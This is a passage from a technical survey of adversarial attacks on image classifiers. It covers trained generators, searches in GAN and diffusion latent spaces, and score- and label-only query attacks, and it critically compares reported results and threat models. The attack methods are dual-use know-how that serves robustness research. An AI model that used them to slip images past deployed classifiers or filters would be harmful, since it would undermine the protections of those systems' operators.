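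The attacker has to find the best layer by trial, usually among about five blocks per network. The same layer worked well against every target model tested, so the attacker only has to search once per surrogate. The chosen layers are not claimed to be optimal.

### Editing the gradient

GE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's three-part loss and changes how the fooling term reaches the generator. By the chain rule, the gradient of L_fool with respect to the generator's weights W is

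∂L_fool/∂W = ∂L_fool/∂x′ · ∂G(x)/∂W

The factor ∂L_fool/∂x′ is an ordinary input gradient, the same kind that FGSM uses. Zhu and colleagues replace it with a direction that depends less on one version of the image:

1. Add a little random noise to x′.
2. Convert the result into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns.
3. Multiply the strength of each frequency by a random number close to 1, and convert back to pixels.
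4. Repeat to get ten variants, compute the surrogate's input gradient for each, average them, and take the sign.

The generator then learns to move its output in that direction. The idea is that networks differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to, so a direction that works across many frequency changes should also work on other networks. The paper puts a minus sign in both the edited gradient and the replacement loss. Taken literally, the two would train the generator to make the surrogate more accurate, so the signs are worth checking before implementing the method. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2024) extends gradient editing into a more general framework.

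### AT-GAN: from noise to adversarial images

All the generators so far modify an existing image. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) train one that instead creates an adversarial image from random numbers z and a label y.

Training has two stages. The first trains an ordinary conditional GAN, whose generator G₀(z, y) draws realistic images of class y. The second makes a copy, G₁, and trains it against the target model while G₀ stays frozen. The loss for G₁ is

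α · H( f(G₁(z, y)), t ) + β · ‖ G₀(z, y) + ρ − G₁(z, y) ‖₂

where H is cross-entropy, t is a wrong class and ρ is a small random noise. The first part makes the target model answer t. The second keeps each image close to the one G₀ would have drawn from the same z.

The results are unrestricted adversarial examples by Song and colleagues' definition, although Wang, He and colleagues call them "non-constrained" and present them as a wider class. They are still constrained, because each has a reference image and a penalty for differing from it. Wang, He and colleagues note that with a very large β the objective resembles that of a perturbation attack.

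AT-GAN's reported success rates are high, especially against adversarial training. On MNIST, it fooled four networks trained on PGD-style examples 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 5.9% to 81.1% for PGD. These rates aren't directly comparable, because PGD had a perturbation budget of 0.3 and AT-GAN had no fixed budget. AT-GAN's rates also depend on the assumption that every image generated for class y shows class y. Wang, He and colleagues mark some of the displayed samples as unrealistic, so it is doubtful that those samples should count as successes.

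The AT-GAN paper argues that its generator learns a distribution of adversarial examples almost identical to that of real images, but the proof relies on a false assumption. It assumes that if two generators produce nearly the same image for every input z, their probability distributions must be nearly the same too. A generator that always draws a black square and one that always draws a slightly lighter square produce nearly identical images, but their distributions have no image in common. The attack's success also contradicts the conclusion. One of the MNIST classifiers misclassifies 0.9% of real test images and 98.7% of AT-GAN's. If the distributions were almost identical, those error rates would be almost equal.

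AT-GAN needs a good GAN for each kind of image. Wang, He and colleagues tested it only on digits, small pictures of clothing, and faces sorted by gender. AT-GAN also can't attack a particular photograph, so it doesn't suit an attacker who must get one specific image past a filter.

### Cost per example and cost of training

Three of the papers timed their generators against gradient-based attacks. For 1,000 adversarial examples, and leaving out training, the times were:

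| Measured by | Generator | Gradient-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | AdvGAN: under 0.01 s | FGSM: 0.06 s; optimisation-based attack: over 3 hours |
| Wang, He and colleagues | AT-GAN: 0.2 s | FGSM: 0.3 s; PGD: 1.8 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | GE-AdvGAN: 0.45 s | momentum attack: 135 s; feature-level attack (NAA): about 13 minutes |

The last row converts Zhu and colleagues' figures of 2,217.7, 7.4 and 1.3 images per second. Comparisons across rows mean little because the hardware, datasets and image sizes differ. Speedups within a row also vary widely. AT-GAN was nine times as fast as PGD with 20 steps, while GE-AdvGAN was 300 times as fast as the momentum attack. Batching and code quality probably account for part of the larger gap.

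Leaving out training understates how much computation generators need. Naseer and colleagues trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on about 80,000 paintings. The surrogate therefore processed 800,000 training inputs, each requiring at least one forward and backward pass. A ten-step gradient attack could process 80,000 images with the same number of passes. The generator's own passes add more computation, so it would have to attack more than 80,000 images before it used less computation overall than the gradient attack. GE-AdvGAN's settings of 60 epochs and ten variants require 600 surrogate gradients for every image in the training set.

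For a test set of 1,000 images, a gradient-based attack is therefore likely to need less computation overall. A generator is worth training when the attacker needs many examples or needs each one immediately. A smaller training set might reduce the computation needed to train the generator. In Nakka and Salzmann's experiments, the fooling rates of all three generator attacks levelled off at around 5,000 training images.

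Xiao and colleagues suggest using the generator's examples, which take little compute to produce, to speed up adversarial training. But the classifier changes throughout this training, so the generator would become outdated unless it was trained further alongside the classifier.

### How trained generators fail

A generator can learn one pattern and use it on every image. LTP's perturbations contain repeating patterns that match the textures detected by the filters they disturb most. *NAT* (2025) attributes this to the attack changing a few neurons that represent closely related concepts while leaving most of the layer nearly unchanged. LTP's loss encourages this because it uses squared distance, so a shift of 10 in one neuron adds 100 to the loss, while a shift of 1 in each of ten neurons adds only 10. To address this, NAT trains against individual neurons instead of the whole layer. Some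 attackers do want a single pattern, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) covers generators that produce one universal perturbation for all images as well as those that adapt to each input.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of loss. When Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP on ImageNet, the generator fooled other networks 94.9% of the time on average with a DenseNet surrogate, but 71.6% with VGG-16, an older design. A gradient-based attack also depends on its surrogate, but switching to a better one requires no retraining, whereas a generator must be retrained.

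Naseer and colleagues found that with longer training, their generator got better at fooling an unseen ordinary network but worse at fooling an adversarially trained version of the same network. They stopped training early when attacking adversarially trained networks, but choosing when to stop requires having such a network to test on.

AdvGAN's loss includes a fixed target class t, so a new target normally requires retraining, whereas PGD only needs one argument changed. Covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 generators, or one that accepts the target class as an extra input. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains its generator to match the distribution of images from the target class, so each new target also needs its own set of images (1,300 in the paper's experiments).

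Training can also go badly. Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all of 100 images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 and a randomly chosen target class for each image. Zhu and colleagues trained AdvGAN on the same architecture with a budget of 16/255, about six times as large, and counted any misclassification as a success. It succeeded 54.7% of the time. Their task was easier, so the difference probably lies in how they trained the generator. GE-AdvGAN reached 95.9% in the same test, but its lead is partly due to the weak baseline. A PGD user who gets a poor result can add steps or restart from another point. AdvGAN's generator always gives the same output for the same image, so its user has to retrain it or refine its output with gradient steps.

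## Searching and steering a pretrained generative model

AdvGAN and its successors train a generator to attack. An attacker can instead take a generative model that already makes ordinary images, leave its weights alone, and look for an output that the target model gets wrong. (Two of the diffusion attacks below first fine-tune the model on the image under attack, but only to make it better at reproducing that image.)

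### Searching a GAN's latent space

Song and colleagues use a conditional GAN that comes with an auxiliary classifier c, a network that learns to name the class of real and generated images. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a 3 that the target model reads as an 8. The attacker draws a random code z⁰, copies it to z, and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

L = L_fool + λ₁ · L_near + λ₂ · L_class

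For an intended class y and a wrong answer t, the terms are:

- L_fool = −log f_t(G(z, y)), where f_t is the probability that the target model gives to t.
- L_near = the average over all entries of the code of max(0, |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε).
- L_class = −log c_y(G(z, y)), where c_y is the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to y.

L_near is zero as long as every entry stays within ε of its starting value. Its purpose is to keep the resulting images varied, although it resembles a perturbation budget. Without it, searches from different starting codes might all end at the same image.

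L_class is meant to keep the image a 3. Song and colleagues hypothesised that the auxiliary classifier c and the target model make largely unrelated mistakes. If so, an image that c classifies as a 3 with high confidence probably is one. But two networks trained on the same digits could easily share some mistakes, so this term can't replace human checks.

To explain why such codes exist, Song and colleagues apply the linear argument behind FGSM to the code instead of the pixels. The argument is weaker here because a code has far fewer entries than an image has pixels, but changing one entry can alter the whole image, so it may change the score much more than changing one pixel could.

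### The certificate and the 88.8%

Some defences come with a proof, or certificate, that no change within a given budget can alter the prediction for a particular image. A defence by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong certified 94.2% of the MNIST test images against L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. An attack within that budget can therefore succeed on at most 5.8% of the images.

For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that this network misclassified and showed each image to five crowd workers, who could also answer that it was not a digit. The majority confirmed the intended digit for 88.8% of the images, with a much lower rate for ones (57.3%) than for eights (96.3%). The workers' majority vote matched the dataset's label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST images, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement on the generated images.

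The certificate is still valid. It covers a small box around each certified test image, made up of every image that differs from it by at most 0.1 in each pixel. A new 7 that differs from a certified 7 by 0.2 in a single pixel is outside that 7's box. The network is guaranteed to classify every image inside the box as a 7, so any 7 it misclassifies must be outside. Song and colleagues found their examples between the boxes, where the proof doesn't apply.

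The two percentages also measure different things, since the 5.8% is a share of test images and the 88.8% is a share of generated images that had already fooled the network. The 88.8% therefore measures how often those images kept their label, and searches that failed to fool the network don't lower it.

Raising PGD's budget to ε = 0.2 also gets past the certificate, and PGD then succeeded 83.5% of the time against the same defence. When people saw an adversarial image next to a real one, they correctly identified the adversarial image 87.6% of the time for PGD and 78.2% of the time for the GAN, compared with 50% for guessing.

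Song and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained networks for MNIST, street-view house numbers and faces classified by gender. Their latent search succeeded 84.2% to 91.1% of the time, compared with 10.4% to 59.9% for PGD. PGD had to start from given images and stay within a small budget, while the latent search had neither restriction. But the latent search had to produce a particular wrong answer, and PGD could produce any wrong answer.

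### Starting from a particular image

Song and colleagues' search begins with a random code, so it can't attack a given photograph. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, train a second network, the inverter I, to turn an image into a code from which the GAN approximately reproduces it. They then look for the nearest code that changes the prediction:

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

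This is a minimum-distance attack like Carlini and Wagner's, but it measures distance between codes instead of pixels. It samples 5,000 codes close to I(x), submits the images generated from them to the target model, and widens the range by 0.01 at a time until an image changes the model's answer. Because the search needs no gradients, it works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

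The search requires many queries. On MNIST, the average distance for a small neural network called LeNet was 1.61. A search that starts at zero and widens by 0.01 each round needs about 160 rounds, or 800,000 queries, to reach that distance for one image. A coarse-to-fine version was four times as fast.

In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, participants judged 71% of the adversarial examples against LeNet to look handwritten, and 78% of the time they rated them more natural than FGSM's examples. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants which digit they saw, and they acknowledge assuming that the label stays the same if the change to the latent code is small.

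Their second experiment shows how this assumption can fail. The target model classified photographs as churches or towers. To change its label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and, in one case, turned a tree into a tower. Zhao and colleagues rightly describe these changes as natural for the domain, but a person might well relabel a picture with a new tower in it, in which case the classifier has made no mistake.

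Inversion is also only approximate, so G(I(x)) may differ visibly from x before the attack has changed anything. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) avoids this by adding the difference between two generated images to the original photograph. If the two generated images are identical, the photograph is unchanged. The sum can also be an image the generator could not have produced.

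### Inverting an image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models need no separate inverter. Ho and colleagues' sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to different images. DDIM, a later sampler, leaves out the fresh noise. At step t it uses the network's noise prediction n̂ to estimate the clean image,

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · n̂) / √aₜ

and then mixes the estimate with the same n̂ at the next, lower noise level:

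xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · n̂

Inversion runs these steps in reverse, from the photograph towards noise. This introduces a small error because the network predicts the noise from xₜ₋₁, while an exact reversal would need the prediction for xₜ, which isn't known yet. For example, suppose a pixel has xₜ = 0.700, aₜ = 0.64, aₜ₋₁ = 0.81 and n̂ = 0.50. The DDIM step gives x̂₀ = 0.50 and xₜ₋₁ = 0.668. If the network predicts 0.48 from xₜ₋₁, inversion returns 0.696 instead of 0.700. Using many small steps keeps the total error low, and denoising the inverted latent nearly reproduces the photograph.

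Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), from 2023, adjusts this latent so that the denoised image fools a surrogate model. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such latents are so sensitive that even a little noise can change what the picture shows. *SCA* (2024) reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 between ACA's images and the originals, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 28% of the brightness range.

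DiffAttack, the method in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), also works on latents from a real image and uses the diffusion model's attention layers to control the change. It disrupts cross-attention, which links regions of the image to words in the text prompt. To preserve the layout, it keeps self-attention, which links regions of the image to each other, close to the original. The paper argues that disrupting cross-attention makes the attack an "implicit" ensemble, since an image that no longer matches its description is likely to confuse other image recognisers as well as the surrogate.

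### Gradients through the denoising chain

To adjust the latent, the attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to it. Computing this gradient with the chain rule means working back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step. Standard software stores each step's intermediate values, so memory use grows with the number of steps and soon exceeds a graphics card's capacity.

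ACA uses a shortcut called the skip gradient. It computes the gradient only as far back as the final, denoised latent and multiplies it by a constant, as if the whole chain only rescaled its input. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few of the intermediate values and recomputes the others as needed, is exact but slower. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids the chain by searching the latent space of the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, so the gradient only has to pass through the decoder. A soft limit on pixel changes keeps the result close to the original.

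Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, make the denoising chain exactly reversible. They keep two copies of the latent, x and y, and update each with the help of the other. In simplified form:

x′ = x + h(y), then y′ = y + h(x′)

Here h is the neural network, which nobody can invert. The program can still recover the pair by computing y = y′ − h(x′) and then x = x′ − h(y), so it can discard the intermediate latents and reconstruct them one at a time during the backward pass. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 GB, while the average success rate on unseen models stayed about the same (67.1% and 67.3%).

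IDATA's second change confines the perturbation to low frequencies, the coarse structure of the latent. In Pan and colleagues' ablation, adding this constraint to the reversible chain lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, although they say it improves transfer. The constraint did keep images closer to the originals, reducing LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a neural network's features, from 0.159 to 0.138.

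The complete method had a slightly higher success rate on unseen models than the best of eight earlier attacks, by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points depending on the surrogate. Its advantage over ACA in similarity is larger, with an LPIPS of about 0.13 compared with 0.38.

### Preference alignment

APA, an attack by Jiang and colleagues, borrows its framing from preference alignment, which tunes image generators to produce pictures that people like. APA instead uses the attacker's preferences, which are that the image should look like the original and that it should fool classifiers. Optimizing a single loss that combines both aims can improve one while worsening the other, so APA handles them in two stages.

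The first stage fine-tunes the diffusion model on the original photograph with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest frozen. The model then tends to produce that photograph even from a somewhat altered latent. The second stage searches for an adversarial latent, keeping each value within 0.4 of its inverted value. It combines gradients for the finished image with guidance from the classifier during the last ten denoising steps. To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, it also averages gradients over the clean-image estimates from intermediate steps, with random resizing, padding and brightness changes.

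APA's average success on unseen models was 12.5 percentage points higher than ACA's when both used the same skip gradient, and 24.4 points higher when APA used checkpointing. When the surrogate was a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, APA's images were also closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.25 or less compared with 0.37 for ACA.

The ablation on that surrogate suggests where the gain comes from:

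| Version of APA | Success on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Gradient for the finished image only | 48.3% |
| With guidance during denoising | 54.9% |
| With averaged, randomly altered images | 62.4% |
| With both | 75.3% |
| With both, and checkpointing | 88.0% |

The most basic version did worse than ACA, which scored 59.5% in the same setting. Fine-tuning on the photograph probably makes it harder to push the model away from that photograph, and the second stage more than offsets this. Random resizing and similar changes also help pixel attacks, so part of APA's lead may have little to do with preference alignment. The effect of checkpointing is also uncertain, because the checkpointed version used 10 inversion steps and the others used 50.

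### Guidance during denoising

The attacks above run the denoising chain, compute a gradient, change the latent and start again. Guidance works within a single run, using the target model to adjust the sample at each step. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) does this with a diffusion model conditioned on the intended class. Dai and colleagues argue that earlier attacks inserted PGD gradients into the sampling process without theoretical justification, and that this produced unrealistic images.

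ScoreAG, the method of Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, derives the push from Bayes' rule. Let y be the class the image should show and y′ the wrong answer. The sampler follows

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s · ∇ log P(f(x̂₀) = y′)

with both gradients taken with respect to the noisy image xₜ. The first term points towards more probable images of class y. It comes from the diffusion model, since it equals −n̂/√(1 − aₜ). The second points towards images that the target model assigns to y′, and s sets its strength.

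ScoreAG gives the target model the clean-image estimate x̂₀, so unlike ordinary classifier guidance, it needs no classifier trained on noisy images. The estimate is least reliable early in the process, when xₜ is mostly noise. APA's guidance deals with the same problem by blending x̂₀ with the original image, most heavily at high noise levels.

To attack an existing photograph, ScoreAG adds a third term that lowers the squared error between x̂₀ and the photograph. In one example, the attack removed a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark, and the classifier labeled the result as a different species of shark. The largest pixel change was 188/255, far above any usual perturbation budget, but the picture still showed a tiger shark.

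### Adversarial examples as samples from a distribution

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, give a formula that covers both pixel attacks and guided diffusion. Their method, AdvPP, defines a probability density over images:

p_adv(x′ | x, t) ∝ p_vic(x′ | t) · p_dis(x′ | x)

The classifier term p_vic is proportional to exp(−c · f(x′, t)), where f is the loss for the target class t, so p_vic is large when the target model classifies x′ as t. The closeness term p_dis is large when x′ resembles the original x. Its simplest version is proportional to exp(−D(x, x′)) for some distance D. Because the terms multiply, an image is probable only if both are reasonably large.

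Sampling means drawing images at random, with each one as likely as its density makes it. Suppose only three images existed, and c = 1:

| Image | Loss f | Distance D | exp(−f − D) | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 5 | 0 | 0.0067 | 11.8% |
| Slightly altered | 1 | 2 | 0.0498 | 87.6% |
| Redrawn as class t | 0 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.6% |

Most draws give the slightly altered image, but some give an image that fails as an attack, so the attacker still has to test each sample. Raising c to 3 makes the chance of getting the original image negligible, but it also raises the share of draws that give the redrawn image, which isn't an adversarial example, from 0.6% to 4.7%.

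With real images, the attacker can't list the candidates, so they draw samples using Langevin dynamics, which takes small steps along the gradient of log p_adv and adds random noise to each step. That gradient, −c∇f − ∇D, is the downhill direction for the loss c · f + D. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a loss of this kind. AdvPP therefore has the same objective as a penalty-based pixel attack, but returns varied samples instead of looking for a single best image.

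If D is the squared L2 distance, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the original. Zhang and colleagues replace this Gaussian with a generative model. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that choosing the distribution implicitly chooses the distance. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues train a model on shifted, rotated and bent copies of the digit, so a bent 7 counts as close to the original even though many of its pixels have changed. For ImageNet, they fine-tune a diffusion model on the photograph. Sampling is then ordinary denoising with a small shift at each step in a direction that lowers f(x̂₀, t). This shift has almost the same form as ScoreAG's push.

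On MNIST, each attack was tuned so that people still recognised the original digit about 90% of the time. AdvPP then fooled an adversarially trained network every time, while PGD fooled it 25.3% of the time. AdvPP's 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the method discards samples that fail and draws again. Fine-tuning or training a model for every image is also slow.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled from the classifier term alone. A normally trained network gave blurred shapes, but an adversarially trained one gave clear pictures of the target digit. So pushing an image towards class t can make it look like t, especially when the target model is robust. In their samples with a plain L2 distance, traces of the target digit show through the original.

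### Strong guidance and lost labels

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou et al., 2025) introduces RiskyDiff, a method designed to keep guided images in their class. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that give matching images and texts similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. An image embedding is drawn from a Gaussian fitted to real images of the class, and a small network screens out embeddings that are unlikely to lead to errors. The diffusion model then receives the image embedding along with the embedding of the class name. During denoising, guidance increases both the target model's loss and the match between the image and the class name.

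Across four ImageNet classifiers, the predicted class differed from the intended class for an average of 70.5% of RiskyDiff's images, 59.7% of AdvDiffuser's and 15.5% of AdvDiff's. AdvDiffuser is an attack similar to RiskyDiff, and Yu and colleagues had to reimplement it. But this measure also counts an image as a success if it really shows a different class, so an attack can score well by generating images of the wrong class.

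On NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied settings, raising the guidance strength s from 10 to 50 increased the error rate from 40.2% to 73.8%. But above 20, Yu and colleagues found many more images that no longer matched their class, including an aeroplane that didn't look like one. A heavier weight on the CLIP match lowers the error rate, which dropped to 15.9% at a thousand times the chosen weight.

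Yu and colleagues inspected images by eye and found that some of the "cats" from AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff weren't really cats, including one that looked more like a tiger. They also retrained classifiers with the generated images added, reasoning that wrong labels would hurt accuracy. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, RiskyDiff's images raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.7%, while AdvDiff's left it unchanged. But images made without any adversarial guidance raised it to 79.4%, so most of RiskyDiff's improvement came from having more data. Retraining gives only indirect evidence about whether the labels are right, and Yu and colleagues did not run a labelling study like Song and colleagues'.

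An optimiser can also fool a network added to protect the label, such as Song and colleagues' auxiliary classifier or RiskyDiff's CLIP score. A low loss therefore means only that this network and the target classifier disagree in the way the attacker wanted.

### What the generator never learned

A generative model also limits which failures an attack can find. If the training set has no sevens with a crossbar, the GAN may never generate one, and the search will then not reveal that a classifier misclassifies every crossed seven. A failed latent search is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A pixel attack can at least reach every image within its perturbation budget.

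In *Fooling machine learning models*, Hu and Pang (2025) search the latent space of a GAN trained on human or cartoon faces, which are not among the target classifier's classes. They look for a face that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels as, for example, an aeroplane. With full access to the classifier, they succeeded more than 97% of the time on average. These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a face has no correct label among the ten classes. Even a better search could not find an adversarial photograph of a cat, because this generator can't produce images of cats.

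## What each attack requires the attacker to know and have

A generative model that covers the target's classes is one thing an attacker may need. Access to the target model is another, and it comes at four levels:

- Weights and gradients: the attacker can run the target model privately and differentiate through it.
- Output scores: the attacker can submit images and see a score for every class, or for the most likely few.
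- Output labels: the attacker can submit images but sees only the winning class.
- No access: the attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model and relies on transferability.

Each level of access includes the ones below it, since anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the label. An attack designed for one level can therefore also be used at every higher level. An attack that does worse than one designed for a lower level is not making good use of the extra information available to it.

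The number of queries an attacker can make is separate from whether they can see the model's weights. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can't see the weights but can submit unlimited images. A commercial service, by contrast, may charge for each query, limit the rate or flag suspicious activity.

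### Replacing the gradient with queries

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack as one in which the attacker starts from an image that the target classifies correctly and must find an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, using at most n queries. The attacker doesn't have the gradient, so it has to work out from the target's scores how to change the image.

One method is to measure slopes. The attacker picks a direction u, submits x + ηu and x − ηu for a small η, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2η. This gives the slope along u. Multiplying it by u and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. Take the linear classifier from earlier, s(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.7, and suppose the attacker can't see its weights:

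| Direction u | Slope along u | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −4 | (−4, −4, 4) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | | (1, −2, 3) |

Eight queries recover the gradient exactly. Any single row estimates it poorly, and the second row has the wrong sign for the first input. For an image with 150,528 values, computing the exact gradient would take more than 150,000 queries, so attackers use far fewer random directions and accept a rough estimate. Other score-based attacks, such as Square Attack, test random changes without estimating the gradient.

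Chen and colleagues adapted six score-based attacks to change diffusion latents instead of pixels. Each attack changes the inverted latent and then the latent at each of the last five denoising steps, using at most 120 queries at each of these six stages, or 720 per image. The best of the six reduced average accuracy on eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The worst, which changes one latent value at a time, reduced it to 70.8%.

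An attacker who sees only labels can't estimate a gradient from small changes to an image, because they rarely change its label. The attacker has to work at the decision boundary, where the label does change. The attack in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts at the original image and moves in a direction θ until the target model misclassifies the image. Binary search finds the distance to that point, f(θ), and takes 13 queries to narrow a range of 50 down to 0.01. The attack then looks for the direction with the smallest f(θ).

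The attacker needs only one more query to check whether a new direction is better. They move the old distance, f(θ), in the new direction and submit the resulting image. If the target misclassifies it, the boundary is closer in that direction; otherwise, it is probably farther away. Each query yields only a yes or no, so label-only attacks need many queries.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. Score-based attacks probably need more than dozens in harder settings, since Chen and colleagues used 720 score queries to reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.3%. A label-only attack on the same diffusion latents was still weaker, leaving accuracy at 39.4%.

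Xu and colleagues ran label-only attacks for up to 10,000 queries per image, or 20,000 for targeted attacks. In one test against CLIP, they counted an attack as successful if its L2 change was below √(0.001d), where d is the number of values in the image. For a 224-by-224 image, this limit is about 12.3, half the L2 change from moving every value by 16/255. Their attack succeeded on 30.7% of images within 10,000 queries.

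Adding gradients from two surrogate models raised this to 78.8%. Surrogates can also reduce the number of queries needed. Against Inception-v4, the attack reached an average L2 distance of 9.3 after 10,000 queries without surrogates, and 9.9 after 2,000 queries with two. These surrogates, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, are closely related to the target, which probably helped.

Many commercial services return scores only for the most likely classes. Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for this case. They adapted Square Attack to it and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, assuming that the service returns only the top score. Their version clearly beat the existing attack but mostly lost to one that uses only the label, so neither top-score attack makes good use of the extra information.

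### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave out

"SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of security paper that organises existing research. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what each query returns, how closely the attacker's data matches the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. In another SoK paper, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) collected 83 recent papers, selected twenty and sorted what each attacker knows into information about the model, data, training and defence.

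Both papers found that attacks with the same label often assume very different things. Suya and colleagues show how this can distort a comparison. A paper had introduced ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses surrogate models, and compared it with Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version first tries adversarial examples made on the surrogates, and runs Square Attack only on the images for which this fails:

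| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

Most of the benefit came from having surrogates at all, and the simpler way of using them was about ten times as efficient.

**Training data and training method.** Attackers with no access to the target may still know a lot about it. Mądry and colleagues tested their defence with attacks generated on an independently trained copy of the network. They called this a black-box attack, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that such an attacker has the architecture, the training data and the original training procedure. Most of the transfer attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared also used the target's training procedure to train surrogates, which was an unstated assumption in the attack papers.

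With this information, transfer attacks came close to white-box ones. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack succeeded 92.6% of the time and the best white-box attack almost always. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that the transfer setting may be easier than researchers had thought. The results could equally mean that these attackers were unusually well informed. BIA, a trained-generator attack that used data from a different source, succeeded only 47.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, but its target was a custom model and Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider the figure unreliable. These comparisons all combine results from separate papers, sometimes with different norms and budgets.

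The conclusion is also weaker for defended models. On five defended CIFAR-10 networks, one transfer attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on average. (Fenaux and Kerschbaum report an average of 47.5%, which doesn't match the five results they list.) Two white-box attacks succeeded about as often (42.1% and 41.7%), but they were tested on a different set of networks. Against a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, the transfer attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

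Suya and colleagues found no attacks that assume the attacker has plenty of data from a source unlike the target's training data. This may be the most realistic case, since anyone can collect images from the web but few outsiders can obtain a company's private dataset.

**Architecture.** An attacker may know the target's exact architecture or only a list of candidates, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat as separate levels of knowledge. An attacker with a list can train several surrogates, but this takes more computation, and at least one surrogate still has to resemble the target.

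**Preprocessing.** A deployed system may crop, resize or compress an image before the classifier sees it. A white-box attacker who perturbs the classifier's input directly assumes they can bypass or reproduce these steps. Even saving the image can undo an attack, because it rounds each value to one of 256 brightness levels. Chen and colleagues found that many of the label-only attack's images returned to their original class after this rounding, because they lay right on the decision boundary. With more queries, the attack moved the images closer to the originals and more of them returned to their original class, so the target's accuracy rose from 37.9% at 360 queries to 45.2% at 7,200.

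An attacker who submits complete image files avoids most of this problem, because each answer reflects whatever the system does to the file, even if the attacker doesn't know what that is.

**The defence in use.** None of the 83 papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected used information about the target's defence, although attackers had used such information to break most of the 2018 ICLR defences. Query attacks get some of this information automatically because they observe the defended model's outputs. With 720 queries per image, Chen and colleagues' best unguided attack reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet models from 83.2% to 9.6%.

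Some defences make the model's responses to queries less useful to an attacker. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying the model's raw scores by a random factor. The predicted label stays the same, but scores may differ between two queries for reasons unrelated to the image, which makes slope estimates like those in the table above unreliable. A label-only attack would be unaffected because it does not use the scores.

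**Compute.** Papers often compare transfer attacks at a fixed number of iterations, typically ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about time instead. They ran several variants of iterated FGSM as targeted attacks for 100 iterations, and SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. When they gave each attack 30 minutes per batch, MIDI-FGSM did better because it runs nearly twice as fast. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it had enough iterations. Running time also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so Cinà and colleagues counted passes through the network instead.

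A latent search needs a generative model that can produce images of the target model's classes. An attacker can download one for common objects, but may have to train one on data from the same field if the classes are medical scans or a factory's own product categories. An attack that needs no training images from its user may still depend on the millions of images someone else used to train the generator.

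### Before the attack and during it

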